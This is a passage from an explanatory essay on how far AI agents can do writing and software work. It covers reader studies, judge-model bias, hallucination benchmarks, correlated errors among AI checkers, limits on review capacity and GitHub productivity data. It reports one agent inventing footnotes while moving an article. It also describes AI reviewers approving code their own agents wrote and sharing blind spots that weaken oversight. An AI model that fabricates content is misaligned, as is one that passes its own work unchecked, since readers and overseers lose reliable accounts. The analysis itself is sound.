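The researchers in *LitReview Arena* judged each draft as a starting point for their own work. A writer who wants to publish an article has a higher standard. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a trial by Anson Ho, one of the group's writers. In February 2026, Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three work tasks. A task counted as complete only if Ho would use the result.

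| Task | What went wrong | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs an economic model with over 40 parameters | The site worked, but many predictions were wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Errors, stiff prose and unsupported explanations | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy the text; another copied it but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

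For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the questions and results of a survey in which people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho had already written an article about the survey, so Claude didn't have to find the subject or collect the data. Its first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the survey questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test.

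Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The errors were spread throughout the article and Ho had to find each one by reading, whereas a programmer can often keep an agent's code and repair the part that fails a test.

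Ho thought Claude's data analysis, its graphs and its limited knowledge of what Ho wanted held it back more than its prose did. Developers are already improving the data analysis and graphs, because they involve code. Even so, Ho expected the article to take longer than the website, despite finding the article easier to do. One reason is that improvements in writing are hard to measure. Another is that there is less money in writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so total pay for software engineering is roughly nine times as large.

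This trial depends on one person's judgment. Ho chose the tasks, knew a model had done them and compared the model's article with one Ho had written. Another editor might have published the draft after an hour's work, or rejected it sooner. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since, and they may not have the same faults. The trial by Hong and colleagues had similar results, but it doesn't show whether a current model could write Ho's article.

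### Blind comparisons of prose

Blind comparisons avoid some of these problems because many readers judge the same texts without knowing who wrote them. The most informative one is Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), in which 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of at most 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated and a detailed description of what the new passage should contain.

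The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained each model to turn the descriptions back into the original passages, which needs no judge or rubric because the model is learning to imitate existing text.

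The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the AI passages with the human ones. The researchers report their preferences as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Odds ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. For example, the expert writers' odds ratio for the fine-tuned models' style was 8.16, which means they preferred the AI passage about 74% of the time. The table converts the odds ratios into shares.

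| Share of choices for the AI passage | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, but fine-tuning reversed their preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that in the same experiment, a majority of the three experts judging each pair preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models. This is higher than the 73% of individual choices because a majority vote exaggerates a consistent preference.

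The result is strong evidence that a model can learn to write good short passages in a particular style. Training also cost little, a median of $81 per author, including producing 100,000 words of raw text. But the human writers were imitating someone else's style, which may not show them at their best. More importantly for articles, the instructions already described what the passage should contain. A magazine could fine-tune a model on its archive, and the model might then draft well from a detailed outline, but someone would still have to do the reporting and write the outline.

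Other comparisons also found that ordinary readers don't strongly prefer human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 stories by five language models. On a five-point scale, creativity averaged 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from an online forum, so they were mostly by amateurs.

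These comparisons cover only the drafting of short passages or stories. None of them tests whether someone would finish a 3,000-word article, pay for it or learn something true from it.

### Why readers, experts and judge models disagree

General readers and experts often want different things from writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked experts and a separate group of 131 general readers to explain their choices. General readers mostly wanted writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to how particular images and sentences worked. They also disliked passages that explained too much, although a reader who wants clarity might welcome the explanation.

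General readers also disagreed with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On writing quality, experts scored 0.41 for the pairs with prompted models and 0.67 for the pairs with fine-tuned ones, while general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. So the general readers' 57% preference for prompted models is an average over people with very different tastes, and doesn't mean that most of them found the AI passages slightly better. Experts agree enough that a developer could train a model to satisfy them, but a model trained on general readers' average preference might suit few of them well.

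Judge models also favour text by other models. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge model gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, so its scores could not distinguish good AI stories from bad ones. Among the human stories, its scores for surprise were almost unrelated to people's scores. Its creativity ratings were most closely related to how detailed a story was, while people's were more closely related to novelty and surprise.

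In *LitReview Arena*, a judge model from the Qwen family ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, while experts ranked them first. The judge agreed with the experts on overall usefulness 61% of the time, compared with 86% among the experts themselves. But on support for claims and research suggestions, the experts agreed with one another only 56% of the time, no more often than the judge agreed with them. The judge's main problem is therefore bias rather than unusually frequent disagreement with experts on every quality. A second judge model from another company agreed with the first about 75% of the time, so adding more judges may only repeat the bias.

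Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the judge examples of the experts' earlier decisions and of research suggestions from human drafts. The correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the writers then rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Both figures are uncertain because there were only ten writers, but the improvement suggests that judges can learn some of what experts value. Li and colleagues derived rubrics from expert writing for the same purpose.

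Judge models are more reliable when an expert has written specific criteria for them to apply. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, models and experts decided whether answers to 101 tasks met criteria that experts had written. Two of the three judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Written criteria suit the parts of an article that an editor can specify in advance, such as an explanation of why each shop closed, but help less with qualities the editor recognizes only on reading the draft.

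A judge also needs enough knowledge to apply the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI answers to a Polish legal exam and compared its marks with a human committee's. The two gave similar scores for language and style, but GPT-4o scored the legal content far too high. It gave the best answer 90 points and the worst 85, while the committee's scores for a strong answer and the worst one differed by 29 points. A judge with the same weakness could approve a well-written but mistaken account of why the main street declined.

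Some studies make judge models look better or worse than they are. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the typical expert gave full marks for fluency to 86% of 1,600 summaries. Two judge models matched the expert score on only 13% and 25% of the summaries, mostly because they marked more strictly. A program that gave every summary full marks would have matched it 86% of the time, but a developer couldn't have used its scores to find the better summaries. The judge models' scores did rise modestly with the experts' scores.

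*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that averaging people's ratings can have the opposite effect. Suppose three editors give an article 1, 3 and 5 out of 5. A judge model that gives it 3 matches their average exactly, so it seems to be a better judge than the editors, who disagree with one another. But the model hasn't resolved their disagreement, and the editor who gave the article 1 still won't publish it.

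### What models do when they don't know

Factual errors are easier to define than bad prose, but a model can make them sound as confident as the truth. The benchmark AA-Omniscience asks models factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. It measures both how many they answer correctly and what they do with the rest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

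$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

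Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 57%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had hallucination rates of only 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%, so a model can achieve a low rate without much knowledge by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

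The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to discourage guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy was only modestly higher. These two rates are not strictly comparable with those above, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2% and later changed it to 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the 51%. A rate calculated over all answers, for example, will normally be much lower than one calculated over only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

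AA-Omniscience tests recall, whereas a model writing an article can usually work from notes or search the web. The test's results matter most when the sources leave something out. If the notes don't include the year the butcher's shop closed, a model that tends to guess may supply a plausible one. That year would look just like the correct dates around it, though a good fact-checker would check it against a source. The invented footnotes in Ho's trial were a mistake of this kind.

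Checking a draft against supplied documents is more practical than checking it against the whole world. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis compares each finished document with its source files. Work that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. A magazine could check a draft against the reporter's notes in the same way. This would catch the invented year, but not a false statement the butcher made in the interview.

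### Sameness

An article can be accurate and well written but much like every other article. This sameness is hard to train against because it is a property of a group of texts, so a judge who reads one draft, or even compares two, may not see it. A reader might enjoy an opening the first time and be tired of it by the tenth article. In the Noema essay *Now Entering*, Horwath (2026) argues plausibly, but without measuring the effect, that companies which give most of their work to the same few models will lose what makes them different.

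In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages by prompted models and none of the human passages. The AI passages came from three companies' models and imitated 50 very different authors, yet nearly all shared features that a program could recognize. When models were each fine-tuned on a single author's books, Pangram flagged only 3% of their passages.

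Experts were much less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more obviously AI-written, while these ratings had far less bearing on general readers' choices. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts, and all three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%. Most of the effect remains unexplained, so a developer can't remove it just by banning a list of phrases.

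Programs can also count repeated sentence patterns. Tutone and colleagues did this for their 200 stories and found little relationship between the counts and people's ratings. Readers even saw stories with more repetitive grammar as slightly more detailed. But people rated the stories individually, so repetition could still be harmful when someone reads many similar ones.

Drafts can also be uniform in structure. In *LitReview Arena*, experts complained that AI drafts read like efficient bibliographies and ended with generic suggestions for future research. Training on expert preferences could fix these faults but make drafts uniform in a new way, because a judge that learns from accepted work may reward familiar forms. Zhao and colleagues recognize this risk, so they give their judge a varied set of expert suggestions. A magazine could also compare each new draft with its recent issues to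 catch a repeated opening or structure. An editor would still have to decide whether the repetition was a fault or part of the magazine's style.

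## How the cost and accuracy of checking limit output

An agent can write another draft or patch for very little money, but a test suite, a judge model or a person still has to check whether it is good enough to use. The amount of usable work therefore depends on the checker.

### Repeated attempts

A perfect checker accepts all good work and rejects all bad work. With such a checker, the chance of ending up with a good result is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

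Most checkers reject some good work and accept some bad work. Let τ be the share of good work that the checker accepts and f the share of bad work that it accepts. If the developer uses one of the accepted pieces, chosen at random, the chance of ending up with a good one is, as Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*,

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad a=\tau p, \qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

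Here a is the chance that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. The part in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted work that is good. It doesn't depend on n, so using more computing power to make more attempts can't raise the chance of getting good, accepted work above a/s.

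Suppose the model makes 100 attempts, of which 30 are good, and the checker accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. It accepts 27 good pieces and 21 bad ones, so only 56% of the accepted work is good. If the checker instead accepts only 2% of bad work, it accepts one or two bad pieces, and 95% of the accepted work is good.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 2% of bad work | Checker that accepts 30% of bad work |
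|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 92% | 56% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 56% |

Rejecting good work does much less harm when attempts are cheap. If the stricter checker accepted only half of the good work, 91% of what it accepted would still be good, and the developer would need more attempts. The harm is greater when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that using a judge model's scores to filter a coding agent's single attempts lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

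### What experiments with imperfect checkers found

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o on short programming tasks, even with unlimited attempts to pass a check, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong. Many researchers in 2024 had hoped that retrying in this way would let weak models match strong ones. The researchers used two sets of tasks, with each set's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted solutions were correct.

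Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong solutions that the checker accepted. If a correct solution earned one point and an accepted wrong one lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, the checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution. The models are now very old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current ones, but the ceiling applies to any model whose checker accepts some bad work.

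In Iyengar's later experiments on one of the same task sets, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are evidently harder to catch, but its accepted work can still be better because it makes fewer of them. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. About 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. However, a company that measured its tests on an older, weaker model would underestimate the share of a newer model's mistakes that they accept.

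Repeated attempts also help less than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ suggests, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The same probably applies to articles. If the reporter's notes don't include the reason the shops on the main street closed, all ten drafts will lack it.

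With thousands of attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. But its most frequent answer was correct for only about 43% of them. For more than half of the problems, therefore, the model produced a correct answer that this method did not select.

### One reviewer's day

Human reviewers may be more accurate than these checkers, but they have limited time, like the magazine editor who could read only twelve drafts a week. With D drafts, T minutes of review time, t minutes per check and a share q that the reviewer accepts, the number used is

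$$U = q \times \min\left(D, \frac{T}{t}\right)$$

A reviewer who has 360 minutes a day and spends 30 minutes on each piece can check 12 pieces a day. If the reviewer accepts half of them, output is 6 pieces a day, whether agents draft 40 or 400. Even if every draft were excellent, the reviewer could approve only 12.

An automatic filter can help by choosing which drafts the reviewer reads. If half of the drafts are good and the filter accepts 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, 75% of what reaches the reviewer is good. The company can then use 9 pieces a day, and the agents need to write only 20 drafts a day to supply them. If the filter accepts only 2% of bad drafts, the company can use almost 12 pieces a day. Because the reviewer can read only 12 drafts a day, the company has to shorten the checks, hire more reviewers or let some work through unread to get past that number.

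Even with this limit, output may be far higher than before. At 50% acceptance, the reviewer spends an hour checking for each piece used. That saves 15 hours of work if a reporter would take 16 hours to write a comparable article. But if a programmer could fix the tax bug in 20 minutes, checking the agent's repairs would take 40 minutes longer than fixing the bug by hand.

Some work isn't worth checking at all. If a good piece brings a benefit b and a bad one does damage c, using everything unread pays on average when

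$$qb > (1-q)c$$

With c equal to four times b, this requires more than 80% of the work to be good. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that how much review a change needs depends mainly on what happens when it breaks, and also on how long people will keep the code and how many of them need to understand it. A dashboard that one person uses for an afternoon can go without review, but a change to the court-booking app's payment code needs it even if agents get such changes right 95% of the time, because one fault could charge hundreds of players twice.

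### A model of the gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They arrange tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at the top, and give each task i two costs:

$$c_A(i)=\frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H(i)=\frac{w\,t(i)}{S}$$

The cost to automate a task, c_A, falls as K, the stock of computing power and reusable knowledge, grows. The cost to verify the work, c_H, rises with the wage w of human checkers and with t(i), the time before anyone can tell from the outcome whether the work was good. It falls with the checkers' experience S. For the tax bug, t is a second or so, while for the decision to build a court-booking app it is months or years. Companies automate a task if c_A is below the wage, and they can afford to check it if c_H is below a budget B.

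These two conditions divide work into four zones. The shares and examples in the table are invented to show how the zones fit together.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40% | Fixing the tax bug |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 30% | Writing a ten-year business plan |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10% | Fitting a new shopfront |
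| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | Building trust with a reluctant source |

In this example, AI can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, 20 percentage points, the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks that meet both conditions. The remaining 30% that AI can cheaply do is risky work, because people can't afford to check it. The gap understates this share because AI can't cheaply do some of the tasks that people can check. Catalini and colleagues recognize this and use the gap as a rough gauge of the pressure on oversight.

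Given these equations, three results follow. As K grows without limit, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, but the share that people can afford to check stays where it was. The verifiable share can never exceed that share, so checking eventually limits how much AI work companies can safely use. The second result concerns experience, which people gain through work and practice and lose at a rate d:

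$$\dot S = T_m + T_{sim} - dS \qquad\qquad S^{*}=\frac{T_m+T_{sim}}{d}$$

T_m is the time people spend on ordinary measurable work, T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and S* is the level at which experience settles. If AI takes over half of the ordinary work and nobody practises instead, S* falls by half and checking costs twice as much. A magazine that stops hiring junior writers could have no one who can edit ten years later. Companies and governments can enlarge the verifiable share by paying for more practice, getting faster feedback, or making firms liable for damage so that they spend more on checks.

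However, the main conclusion is close to an assumption. Computing power, K, appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so increasing it can't make checking cheaper. The model also takes the wage and the budget as fixed, and assumes that people do less ordinary work as AI spreads. The result about experience is sensitive to the fixed wage. When Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience in an extension, more experience makes checking more expensive, whereas in the core model it makes checking cheaper.

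Another strong assumption is that AI work adds to output only if someone can verify it. An unchecked dashboard that saves its user an afternoon would add nothing. The reviewer's example suggests a less extreme rule, in which companies also use unchecked work when it is good often enough and its failures do little harm.

Catalini and colleagues do consider letting AI do the checking. In that case the cost to verify becomes

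$$c_H^{*}(i)=\min\left\{\frac{w\,t(i)}{S},\ \frac{\xi}{K}\right\}$$

where ξ is a constant. Checking now gets cheaper with computing power as well, and the measured limit disappears. They call this an illusion, because an AI worker and an AI checker may make the same mistakes. But the model represents this danger by a penalty that they assume to be much greater than 1 and don't estimate. So whether human attention really limits output depends largely on how good AI checkers are and how often they share the worker's mistakes.

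### How well AI reviewers find faults

Programmers have already handed over a lot of code review to AI. Osmani quotes GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these pull requests, and a different product reviewed 45,269, including a few thousand that had both kinds of review. The data don't show how many of these pull requests a person also read.

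The practice seems more common inside companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In the survey, 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The second result favors the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool and is likely to find customers among companies short of reviewers.

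In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A company can therefore have a human reviewer on every change and still depend on automatic checks for much of the detail.

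In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known faults in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then tested whether AI reviewers could find the faults in those pull requests. The best two reviewers found about a third. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found 8.1%, even though judge models rated 78% of its comments as useful.

If 20% of pull requests contain a fault and an agent catches a third of them without raising false alarms, about 14% of the ones it approves are still faulty. Pereira and colleagues reasonably conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide alone what to merge. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Checking the flags removes false alarms but does not find the faults the tool missed.

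The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any human reviewers had missed all 174 faults, and an AI second reader that finds a third of them would be valuable. The two best agents did better on serious faults, finding nearly half of them. These agents used GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, and current models would probably find more. However, the test was easier because it left out faults that Claude Opus 4.5 judged impossible to detect from the code alone.

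*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that software projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, a significantly smaller share than they adopted from human reviewers. The AI suggestions they did adopt added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did. The suggestions they didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong, but reading them took up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

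### Shared blind spots

A company could add a second AI checker and accept only work that both approve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

$$FA = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each checker accepts 30% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of false claims will get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 30% will get past both, and the second checker will catch nothing that the first missed.

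Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models that judged true and false claims. They used small classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies these correlations to the earlier example, in which 30% of attempts are good and each checker accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. It assumes that mistakes about good work have the same correlation.

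| Checking | Share of accepted work that is good |
|---|---|
| One checker | 56% |
| Two, correlation 0.36 | 69% |
| Two, correlation 0.26 | 71% |
| Two, unrelated mistakes | 79% |

So a second checker helps considerably even when it shares mistakes with the first, but choosing it from a different family hardly matters. Gorbett and colleagues found the same in their data, where pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The second checker's accuracy seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

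Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. This was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and even a hundred such judges would be worth only about 2.5. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people were divided.

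Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their abilities rose, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. However, better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the share of bad work that each checker accepts falls from 30% to 10% while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. By the formula above, the share that both accept falls from 15% to 6%. The remaining mistakes are harder to notice because, when one checker accepts bad work, the other is more likely to accept it too.

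Evidence from outside the model can improve accuracy more than another opinion can. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) studied panels of judge models that decided whether code was correct. Running tests in the closest cases, 16.2% of the total, raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. Relying on the tests alone gave 87.6%, so the panel's opinions lowered accuracy. For the article, comparable evidence would be the council's record of when each shop closed, or a call to the butcher. An agent can look up the record, but a panel that only rereads the draft will probably accept a wrong date if it is plausible.

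Repeating a check helps on some tasks but not others. Iyengar compared one judgment with the majority of nine, drawn from eight judge models. On difficult science questions, using nine judgments raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A company can find out whether repeated checks would help with its own task by having experts mark a small sample. Iyengar's method uses such a sample to divide spending between new attempts and checks.

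Developers can also make checkers stricter. The method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) breaks a solution into parts, has one model identify possible errors in each part, and has another vote on whether each error is real. This approach is sensible because accepting less bad work raises the highest quality the output can reach, while rejecting more good work only means that more attempts are needed.

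Catalini and colleagues are right that AI workers and checkers share blind spots, and that agreement between them can create false confidence. AI checks still help, since two imperfect checkers usually do better than one, though tests or records are more reliable than either. The danger is greatest when a company stops reading work because several models approved it, since their agreement may be only about as informative as two independent opinions.

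### Checking only the end of a chain

A company can also spend less time on checks by making each one cover more work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist whose job has five steps: define a business question, find the data, analyse it, draft a report and present it. AI could do the middle three. The data scientist could check the result of each of those steps, or let each AI step pass its result straight to the next and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call these linked steps a chain, and in their model checking takes the same effort however long the chain is.

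But a longer chain is more likely to fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, each check takes 30 minutes, and the data scientist has the AI redo whatever fails. Checking the three steps separately takes 3 × 30/q minutes on average, and checking once at the end takes 30/q³.

| Success rate per step | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
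| 60% | 150 minutes | 139 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 41 minutes |

Checking every step is better below about 58%, but above that the chain is faster, and the saving soon becomes large. This is why Demirer and colleagues expect productivity to rise unevenly as models improve. A better model may change little until it is reliable enough for a company to reorganize the work around a longer chain, at which point productivity jumps.

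Chains can also lead people to automate tasks that they still do better than AI. The data scientist may be better than AI at finding data, but doing that step by hand means interrupting the chain and then handing the result to the AI. If AI finds suitable data often enough, including the step in the chain takes less work overall.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on how people used Claude. They found that the steps people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. Of two similar steps, the one whose neighbours went to AI was more likely to go to AI too. People also used AI less in jobs where the steps suited to it were scattered. These patterns fit the theory, but the order of the steps in each job came from a language model, and the data don't show whether people skipped the checks between neighbouring AI steps.

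The model also assumes that checking the report takes no longer when AI has also found the data. That seems optimistic, because a report can look fine even when it rests on the wrong data. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the final check accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. Then about 4% of accepted reports are bad with a one-step chain, compared with 11% with a three-step chain. To keep the same quality, the data scientist would have to check the earlier steps too, which would use up part of the time saved.

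Long chains should therefore suit software with good tests, where a final check can catch faults from any step. The reviewer with 12 checks a day could then approve 12 complete features instead of 12 small changes. Articles offer fewer opportunities for long chains. Demirer and colleagues contrast preparing a lecture, where the steps that suit AI are consecutive, with tutoring, where they alternate with questions from the student. Reporting on the main street is more like tutoring, because the butcher's answer may change whom the reporter calls next. An agent could still do the steps after the last interview, from outline to finished draft, and leave the editor one long text to check.

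## From code written to software shipped and used

If checking limits output, making code easier to write should increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software shipped and used. Economists can test this because developers leave records of most stages of their work. On GitHub, a developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, opens a pull request, and may later publish a numbered version of the program, called a release.

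### What changed when developers adopted AI

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole assignment, work alone and return a pull request. The researchers identified users from Microsoft's subscription and usage records and from traces in public code. For example, they counted a developer who had committed a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads for instructions, as a user of that agent.

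Developers often try a new tool when they are busy, so a simple comparison of their work before and after would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had been about as active in the preceding weeks. They used the earlier year because many developers in the adopter's own year were probably using AI without leaving a trace. For each pair i and week t, they estimated

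$$Y^{T}_{it}-Y^{C}_{it}=\sum_{k}\beta_k\,\mathbf{1}\{t-t_i^{*}=k\}+\alpha_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Each Y is a developer's output in one week divided by that developer's average weekly output before adoption. T marks the adopter, C marks the match, and t* is the week of adoption. β_k is the effect k weeks later, α_i accounts for lasting differences between the two developers, and ε is chance variation. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 8 and the match goes from 5 to 6, the difference is 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8, a gain of 80% of the adopter's earlier output.

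The table gives the average gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Projects are the separate codebases a developer contributes to in a week.

| | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |
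| Sum | 1,628% | 290% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 30% |

The cumulative gain in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three. With all three, the gain is only about 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

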